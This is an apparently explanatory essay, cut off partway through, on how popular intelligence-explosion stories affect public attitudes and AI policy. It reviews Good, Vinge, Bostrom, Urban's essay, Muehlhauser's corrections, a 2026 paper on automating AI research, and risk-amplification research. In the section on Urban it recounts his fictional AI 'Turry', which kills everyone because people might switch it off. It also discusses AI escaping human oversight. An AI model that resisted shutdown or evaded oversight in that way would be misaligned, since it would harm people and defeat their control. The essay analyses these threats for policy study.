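# How popular stories of an intelligence explosion affect public attitudes and AI policy

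## What the intelligence explosion claim says, and how to judge its retelling

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven AI research moves so fast that years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good put the phrase into print in 1965. Most people who know the idea know it from popular stories rather than in its technical form. These stories include essays, books, films, videos, scenarios and news reports for a general audience, and they often end in human extinction.

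People disagree about whether such stories do any good. Defenders think the public and lawmakers must understand the danger early because rules take years to write. Critics reply that the stories exaggerate, that fear makes people give up, or that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI causes now. These are largely empirical claims about what people believe and do after hearing a story. Testing them requires a clear idea of what the original claim says and what would count as helping.

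In recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind the explosion, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. It is the top tier in the popular division of AI into narrow, general and superintelligent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the next. The loop could run for years at a steady pace, an explosion could stall short of superintelligence, and people might build a superintelligence and keep control of it.

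### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reached the explosion in a few short steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
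5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth follows from the third only with further premises, although Good thought it beyond question. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and may take a long time to do so. Suppose each generation's improvement is half the size of the previous one. The gains are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum never exceeds twice the first gain. An explosion needs improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough, as well as the computing power and experiments to produce them. Most of the current expert debate concerns this gap between the third and fourth steps.

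Good's tone also differed from that of many later versions. His abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A Gizmodo account of Good's life and work notes that discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave out his argument. Not every version keeps the condition about docility, however. The quotation page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth includes the sentence about survival but ends the main passage at the last invention and doesn't mention control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept the condition when he quoted Good in an essay on the "singularity", a related term for the point at which superhuman intelligence transforms the world (Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Without the condition, readers see a promise of endless invention and miss that Good already considered control an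 open problem.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect the structure of his argument.

### The expert version of 2026

Twenty-two researchers published a much more guarded form of the claim on September 28, 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks whether AI could speed up AI research and development (R&D) through software alone, meaning better algorithms, data, code and training methods on roughly fixed hardware. It focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The research organisation Forethought had described the same possibility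 earlier, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and two of its contributors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, are among the 22.

The list of names drew much of the attention. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Several work for companies that the proposed rules would cover, which gives them rare knowledge of the subject but also a stake in it.

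Their evidence begins with what AI already does inside those companies. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026 AI was completing 26% of internal R&D work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. None of the work reached the top grade of full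 autonomy. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's estimate of its own work, graded by its own product, though this does not easily explain the increase.

In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence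 METR's researchers had found most informative.

At double the pace, a year of progress takes six months, which is a large change for one company but still far from years of progress in months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a more urgent conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), arguing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Before the METR assessment, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

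The reason to expect more than a doubling is the size of the workforce that AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) per day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, 10^13 tokens would amount to 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes expert-level AI researchers that cost no more to run than today's models, and nobody has built these yet.

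Against this the authors set four frictions:

- **Diminishing returns.** As researchers use up the easy ideas, the same rate of progress takes more and more work. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's efforts.
- **Computing power and data.** New ideas need experiments. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Nobody yet knows whether they must.
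- **Tasks that resist automation.** If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at the old speed, one step after another, research would go ten times faster and no more.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or longer, and a cleverer researcher cannot simply skip it.

The authors call the evidence on these frictions preliminary and mixed, and other specialists disagree about how to read it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes one camp that sees the start of Good's loop and another that sees ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. The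 think tank IFP concluded in August 2026 that evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that the resulting acceleration and its dangers are less well understood.

### A small model of the feedback loop

A little algebra shows why diminishing returns matter so much. Let S be the level of software, R the total research done so far, and r the returns to research, with

S = R^r

Now let AI do all the research, so that R grows at a rate equal to S. Better software means faster research. For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but AI now works twice as fast. Dividing the first number by the second gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before:

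2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.7 times as long. If r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so even at twice the speed it takes twice as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months |
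|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 12, 8.6, 6.2, 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

AI improves AI in every row. Only when r exceeds 1 does progress accelerate, so recursive self-improvement alone does not make an explosion.

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest central estimates that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's earlier work on three subfields of AI. Their own model is slightly more general than the small model because it separates the returns to adding more researchers at one time (λ) from the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β), with r = λ/β. The small model is the case λ = 1. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.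 By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling took 12 months instead, with the same returns, the nine doublings would take nearly four years.

The estimates of r are uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more computing power, in which case the true r is lower. On the other hand, the estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes them too low.

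The small model leaves out limited computing power and slow experiments. It also leaves out tasks that still need people, because it assumes that AI does all the research from the first day. It keeps r fixed, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. With r = 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, which cannot happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that such runaway curves require the time for one trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. A fixed three-month training run would rule that out, but it would still allow growth faster than exponential, which Ord treats as a separate and neglected case.

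Some bottlenecks may matter less than they seem. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced runaway growth within six years. The result covers the wider economy as well as software, and the difficulty that Ord describes applies to it too.

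In the estimates above, a doubling of S means roughly that developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. It is easy to misread all these models as saying that intelligence doubles. How much smarter the next model becomes is a separate question, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has a good way to combine gains in efficiency and gains in ability into one number.

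### What the warnings ask for

The authors fear that an explosion would happen faster than society could adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and let whoever leads escape the usual checks on power. They ask governments to prepare in three ways. The most immediate is to make AI development more visible to outsiders. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve, and independent auditors would examine systems before staff use them internally. CSET says this is needed because outsiders now depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

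Governments should also be able to steer or slow the process. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research institute where Chan works, mentions safety requirements for further development, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. The last group of measures covers adaptation and includes emergency plans for cyberattacks, job losses or loss of control.

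Safety governance here means specific measures such as incident reporting, independent testing, safety standards and powers to pause development. A general wish for AI regulation is too vague to count, since people who share it may disagree about every specific proposal.

Such measures face serious objections. They cost money and take time, and a pause would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Large firms can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones and have more influence over the wording of the rules, so regulation may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Governments could also misuse the powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed mechanism that lets a government slow every developer except a favoured one. A country or company that slows down alone may also fall behind rivals that do not, so the authors want international agreements and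 technical means of verifying them.

These objections apply much more strongly to some measures than to others. A government worried about rivals would give up little by requiring incident reports, but it could lose a great deal by pausing unilaterally. Similarly, nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, but they disagreed over "red lines" that developers must not cross. A story that builds support for incident reporting therefore has a different effect from one that builds support for a pause.

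### Three tests for a story

Three terms from public opinion research help describe how a story affects its audience. A frame is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. Writers can present the same METR finding as a step towards extinction, a threat to jobs or a lead over China. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. It is separate from their opinion on the issue, so a voter may strongly favour AI testing and still choose a candidate based on the price of food. Efficacy is the belief that a proposed response would work and that people can bring it about, and frightened people who lack this belief have little reason to act.

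A story helps safety governance to the extent that it passes three tests.

**Does it leave people with accurate beliefs?** Present evidence supports the belief that an intelligence explosion is possible, that it had not begun when Chan and colleagues wrote, and that experts disagree about its likelihood for identifiable reasons. Being sure of extinction is inaccurate, and so is dismissing the whole idea as science fiction. Small changes in wording can matter. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a generally careful report for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) wrote near the top that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where the researchers had written "could". Olson reported further down that the researchers consider it far from certain, but readers who stopped early took away a stronger claim than the researchers had made. Similarly, the summary line of Scripps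 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the doubled pace without the wide range around it.

**Does it raise support for specific measures?** The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to see a story or not, then ask them about named policies. Comparing a film's audience with everyone else gives much weaker evidence, because people who choose to watch a film about dangerous AI may already have been worried. Researchers should also mention a policy's drawbacks when they ask about it, because support for independent testing that disappears once people hear about higher prices or Chinese competition will not last through a legislative debate.

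**Does it raise salience and action?** Surveys can measure salience by asking people to rank AI against other issues, or to name the country's most important problem without choosing from a list. Action includes votes, donations and letters to representatives. Stated intentions are a poor substitute for it, since telling an interviewer you plan to write to Congress is much easier than writing.

A story can do well on one test and badly on another. A film that convinces viewers that machines will kill everyone within two years might push AI up their list of concerns but also persuade them that audits are pointless. A sober briefing might inform its readers well but reach only a few hundred people. Surveys most often record worry, but a story that only makes people worry passes none of the tests, because someone can fear superintelligence and still misunderstand how it might arise, oppose every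 proposed rule and never mention the subject to a politician.

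## How the claim was simplified into three tiers of AI

Good's argument had a single threshold, the ultraintelligent machine. The version most people know took shape over about twenty years and has three tiers of AI, a staircase of intelligence levels and two possible endings. It leaves out most of the conditions that determine whether an explosion happens.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The rest of the paper is more careful. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that enhancing people was probably easier than building AI alone. He also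 allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could have had ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

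In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress keeps accelerating, a pattern he called the "Law of Accelerating Returns". He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Good's condition about control received little attention, since only about 20 of the book's 700 pages deal with dangers. Kurzweil thought AI would share human values because people would merge with it. Critics objected that he had applied a pattern from computer hardware to software and much else.

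Control returned to the centre in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also put the explosion into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort, by people or machines, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in the system requires. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, but if the next gain also requires twice as much effort, the rate does not change.

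After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, as it does at r = 1 in the doubling-time model. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last and there is an explosion. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, even if the machine does all the work.

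Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. Progress might depend on a single missing insight, a system that can read could quickly absorb the internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. He concluded that the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years), though he didn't exclude a slow one lasting decades or centuries.

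The formula is true almost by definition, because any observed rate of progress fits it with the right choice of recalcitrance. Bostrom also offered no unit of intelligence, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a date. It is useful for isolating the main disagreement, which is how quickly further gains get harder. Popular versions kept the machine's growing effort but mostly left out the recalcitrance.

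### Tim Urban's essay

Tim Urban, who writes the illustrated blog Wait But Why, drew on all three. He published the first half of his two-part essay, *The artificial intelligence revolution* (Urban, 2015), on January 22, with a line from Vinge at the top. It was shared about 22,000 times on social media before the second half came out later that month. Y Combinator (2018) introduced Urban as someone whose posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox had been read millions of times. A reader on Product Hunt counted 23,532 words in the essay, so some people who opened it may not have finished it.

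Wait But Why (2015) sorts AI into three tiers: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), which specialises in one task; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at least as capable as a human across the board; and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is above both. The tiers help newcomers quickly see that a chess program differs in kind from a superintelligence, and that the warnings were about something nobody had built. But they also turn a question about how fast AI improves into a sequence of stages, in which ASI simply follows AGI. And they make all-round human ability the trigger for an explosion, whereas the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe needs only AI that can do AI research, which could still be poor at many other things. Someone watching for AGI might therefore miss the start of the explosion.

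Urban's staircase ranks animals by intelligence, with people above chimps. A machine two steps above people would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps, which cannot even grasp that humans build skyscrapers. The comparison shows clearly that superintelligence would mean better thinking as well as faster thinking. Vinge had made the same point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. But the drawing leaves out recalcitrance. Urban imagines a machine that spends years on a low step, then hours on a higher one, and eventually climbs four steps every second, which assumes that the steps never become too hard. He concedes in a footnote that the animals' positions are not based on numerical data.

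The comparison of the "village idiot" with Einstein comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the gap between them is tiny next to the gap between a chimp and the village idiot. Differences between people look large to us, so a machine might pass through the whole human range before anyone had time to react. The blogger Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quoted Urban's most dramatic version, in which an AI needs decades to understand the world as well as a four-year-old, then unifies physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban adds that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. Such a word would have no use, because IQ scores compare people with each other, and on the usual scale this one would be 857 standard deviations above the average.

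The 90 minutes are also hard to reconcile with a 2013 survey that Urban reports in the second half of his own piece, in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how long the step from AGI to ASI would take. The median answer was a 10% chance that it would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty years or less. Progress has been slower than the image suggests, and Yudkowsky has since accepted that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not withdraw the claim that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's.

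To illustrate accelerating progress, Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. He calls the time needed for that much change a "Die Progress Unit" and estimates it at over 100,000 years for hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after the invention of farming, and a couple of hundred years after the Industrial Revolution. The thought experiment counters the common assumption that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty, but it is weak evidence because Urban chose the intervals by imagining people's reactions. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) pointed out that economists and others dispute the general claim of acceleration, which may hold for information technology but not for energy and transport.

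Part 1 also follows Kurzweil in comparing the computing power that $1,000 buys with an estimate for the human brain. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a later summary, repeats the comparison, which measures calculations rather than intelligence. Muehlhauser expected computers to exceed the brain in raw power before anyone knew how to build AGI with them. Urban gives one sentence to recalcitrance, without using the term. He mentions the doubters' reply that each advance in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel the exponential growth.

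The essay ends with an image of humanity on a balance beam, with the arrival of ASI likely to knock humanity off towards either extinction or immortality. The image makes the stakes clear, and Urban restores Good's condition about control, which many retellings leave out. Much of Part 2 explains why a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. In its best-known passage, a handwriting machine called Turry, whose only goal is to write as many notes as possible, kills everyone because people might switch it off and their atoms are useful.

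The beam leaves out middle outcomes, including those that are merely good or merely bad. On average, the experts in the 2013 survey gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out good or extremely good, 31% that it would turn out bad or extremely bad, and 17% that it would be roughly neutral. Urban noted that the question was about AGI, and guessed that the neutral share would be smaller for ASI. The designer Mike Davidson recommended the essay on his blog, Mike Industries, in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), and described the most likely outcomes as "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality".

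The ending also gives a mixed message about whether people can reduce the risk. Turry's makers have a safety rule against connecting self-learning AI to the internet, but they break it for an hour because they fear their competitors. Their lapse is a reasonable argument for outside enforcement. Yet Urban calls any attempt to contain an existing ASI laughable, and he places his hope in what people do before one exists.

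### Muehlhauser's corrections

Muehlhauser, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, agreed with the essay in general but replied to it passage by passage. Some of his corrections are factual. Nobody had emulated a flatworm's brain, although Urban believed someone had, and almost no neuroscientist expected to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2030. Kurzweil's reputation for being right 86% of the time came from grading his own predictions, and independent graders gave him a much lower score. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 rather than 2040 among the most-cited AI scientists.

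Muehlhauser also disputed Urban's claim that most routes to AGI involve an AI improving itself. He thought self-improvement would matter mainly after AGI, and that human engineers would do most of the work before it. He added that almost nobody was working directly on recursive self-improvement, which was true in 2015 but isn't now. He also objected to the 90-minute ascent, because much knowledge comes from interacting with the world and even a one-second experiment is slow for a fast machine. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about training runs.

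He also disagreed that secret AI projects would go unnoticed. He suggested that someone could draw up a list of 500 researchers that probably included the 150 most talented, and that people would notice if some of them stopped appearing in public. He conceded that this might not work decades later, when there would be many more projects.

Muehlhauser considered his correction about safety the most important. Urban had imagined developers who plan to fix a machine's goal once it is intelligent enough. Muehlhauser doubted that most designs could be made safe at that stage, just as a security expert could not make Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years, because its makers never designed it for that. In 2017 he added a note that other specialists disagree about how hard the problem is.

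One correction, however, made the picture more alarming. Many of the worried experts Urban described were gloomier than he suggested, and put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence at 65% to 85%. Muehlhauser was also relieved that Urban had told readers that nobody serious expects machines to turn evil as in films. He was tired of clearing up that confusion, even among AI scientists. MIRI had its own interest in the subject, and the reply ends by inviting gifted mathematicians to apply for a job.

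### Which tier is the AI of late 2026 in?

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. NPR (November 2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a non-profit's test of seven chatbots. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, although Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test.

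Such AI is not narrow. Geekflare's *Artificial Narrow Intelligence (ANI)*, a glossary entry updated in January 2026, still classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it works only with language. But proofs, contracts, software and election rules all consist of language, so this "narrow" domain covers a large part of office work. AGI doesn't fit either if it means matching people in every area, and ASI fits only if the AI is judged on parts of mathematics alone.

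A defender of the tiers could say the comparison is unfair, because the systems that prove theorems are not necessarily the chatbots that voters use, and even a brilliant mathematician who hasn't looked up the registration deadline will get it wrong. Deciding whether such systems are AGI would still require choosing a definition. METR lists several, including one from OpenAI's 2018 charter that requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a system could meet without meeting Urban's.

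The three tiers are misleading because they treat intelligence as one quantity, like height. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures alone do not disprove outstanding general intelligence. Excellent results on one kind of task are also weak evidence of ability on others. A reader who relies on the tiers is likely either to dismiss AI because of the voting errors or to mistake the proofs for a sign that superintelligence has arrived.

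### A graded alternative

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a finer scheme in 2023. The published version, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). The examples are those the researchers gave in 2023, as reproduced on the blog Zbigatron.

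| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | The protein model AlphaFold | None yet (this would be ASI) |

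Level 0 means no AI. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and the researchers placed ChatGPT there as a general system. Urban's ASI is still one corner of the grid, but a system no longer has to reach human-level generality before it can be superhuman at something.

This describes the AI of late 2026 much better. The proof of a theorem that had resisted specialists for nearly fifty years suggests at least Virtuoso performance in some research mathematics, and one can say so without claiming anything about elections. An overall rating is harder because the general levels require a system to reach the threshold on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the AI of about 2024 was still only Emerging by that standard. Today's systems may well have moved up, but how far depends on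 which tasks one counts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, found that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

The grid also simplifies. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to its treatment of generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks. Neither version indicates how long the next step would take, so the graded schemes also leave the question of recalcitrance open.

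### The case for simplifying

A five-by-two grid would have been a poor way to introduce the subject to people who had never thought about it. Urban said he wanted to move readers out of the camp that prefers to think about other things, even if they ended up totally uncertain. In terms of the three tests, he wanted salience and didn't ask for agreement. His essay also contains more doubt than its reputation suggests. He describes experts who think ASI is far off or impossible, reports the survey figures that undercut his most dramatic scene, and includes several sceptics in his reading list. Muehlhauser guessed that the two posts were among the most-read introductions to machine superintelligence since Kurzweil's book. Rob Miles, commenting on Muehlhauser's reply, thought the posts came closer to the truth than almost anything else written for the same audience.

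This is decent evidence that the essay reached readers and gave them a better account than the films had. The evidence that it changed their views is anecdotal. The Product Hunt reader wrote that it had completely changed how they pictured the future, but people who feel that way are the most likely to post about it.

The sharpest criticism of the tiers came from *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022), on the business-minded site TechTalks, which cites Urban as an example and complains that too many corporate and government presentations open with the tiers. It calls the three a false continuum and warns of anchoring, the tendency of a first number or idea to pull later judgements towards it. In one experiment, psychologists asked some people whether Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he had died before or after 140. Both ages are absurd,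 but the two groups' average guesses at his age at death were 50 and 67. Mentioning superintelligence might distort judgements of present-day AI in the same way, though the experiment tested guesses at a number, not views of technology. The article also compares AGI to griffins and unicorns, which is much less convincing now than when it was published, weeks before ChatGPT came out.

The scheme has since become standard teaching material. ISB Executive Education's *AI at a Glance* teaches it to managers, and UBS's *The evolution of artificial intelligence* presents the tiers to the bank's clients as "three phases of AI", which suggests that each one follows from the last. Neither may have taken the scheme from Urban, but both show how little of the argument remains when the tiers are presented on their own.

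Urban's date for superintelligence was simplified in a similar way. The 2013 survey did not ask for a date, so Urban estimated one. He took the median date for AGI, 2040, and added the 20 years he guessed, from the other answers, that experts would allow for the step to ASI. In the essay he calls the result, 2060, a ballpark estimate and shows the calculation. Knowledge at Wharton's report on a talk he later gave at the business school described 2060 as the median expert prediction.

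## How the story spreads through media and events

Someone else reported Urban's rough estimate of 2060 as an expert forecast. News of a danger often changes like this as people pass it on. They drop some details and exaggerate others, and the public may react far more strongly or weakly than specialists would expect. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some risks that experts rate as fairly minor cause great public concern and large social and economic effects. Researchers have since applied the paper's framework to epidemics, food scares and twenty years of American news about hazards. It also suits the intelligence explosion, which nobody has experienced and most people know only from other people's accounts.

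### From an event to its ripple effects

The framework follows a risk through four steps:

1. **Something happens, or someone gives a warning.** An accident, a research result or an open letter can start the process. People notice some of its features and overlook others.
2. **People and organisations pass it on.** Kasperson and colleagues call them amplification stations. A station can be a scientist, a newspaper, a campaign group or a friend. According to *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*, each one filters the signal, decodes it, draws inferences and compares it with other messages.
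3. **The public responds.** People worry, change what they buy, complain to politicians or do nothing.
4. **The response has wider effects.** These "ripple effects" include lawsuits, higher insurance costs and lost trust in institutions, and they can far exceed the direct harm.

A station can also weaken a signal, for example when an editor decides that a story is too technical to print.

Genetically modified (GM) food went through most of this sequence. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts that worrying but unpublished research findings led to more media coverage of GM food, and people then saw it as riskier and less beneficial. When coverage declined, perceived risk seemed to decline too, but perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year.

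A signal event is an incident whose influence exceeds its direct damage because people read it as a sign of worse to come. The classic case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody directly but did lasting harm to the reputation of nuclear power in the United States. *Media amplification under the floodlight* adds that signal events are often new kinds of hazard, with features that are worrying in themselves.

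*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, lists four things that strengthen a signal as it spreads: the volume of information, dispute, dramatisation and symbolic associations. Dispute can strengthen a signal even when some experts are reassuring, because open disagreement makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Reach alone may matter less, since a message can spread widely on social media without making people more afraid.

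*The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review, stresses that the framework is not a theory. People can use it to make sense of what happened, but not to predict which warning will catch on. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of concern, which society then raises or lowers. For GM food, regulators' assessments could serve as that baseline. An intelligence explosion has no such baseline because experts disagree about it, so a strong public reaction isn't automatically an overreaction.

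### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1988 paper, studied how people judge hazards and found that death rates explain only part of their judgments. Much of the rest depends on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard could kill many people at once, threatens future generations and seems beyond control. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and not well understood by scientists. *The role of risk perception in willingness to respond*, a study of health workers and the West African Ebola outbreak, calls these factors "dreaded" and "unknown". *The social amplification of risk*, a later article with the same main title as the 1988 paper, also mentions whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can influence it.

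Runaway AI scores high on all of these. In the popular story, people lose control of it and it kills everyone, so there are no future generations. Nobody outside a few companies chose the risk. It has never happened, and the people who build AI systems cannot fully explain how those systems work. Cars, by contrast, kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but drivers know them well, choose to use them and feel in control.

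Slovic considered ordinary people's views of risk consistent and reasonable, and it makes sense to care about future generations as well as this year's deaths. But an imaginary machine can score as high on dread as a real one, so dread isn't evidence that a danger is real.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to press for AI rules, expect the same two qualities to drive audiences away. They cite research in which reminders of death made people defensive and inclined to play down or reject the message. An AI takeover is also unlike anything most people have experienced, and people engage less with information they cannot relate to themselves. The explosion in particular feels unrealistic because it depends on compounding progress, and even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth.

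Both accounts could be right. Dread may shape people's answers when an interviewer asks how dangerous AI is, while avoidance determines whether they think about it again the next day.

### Film images

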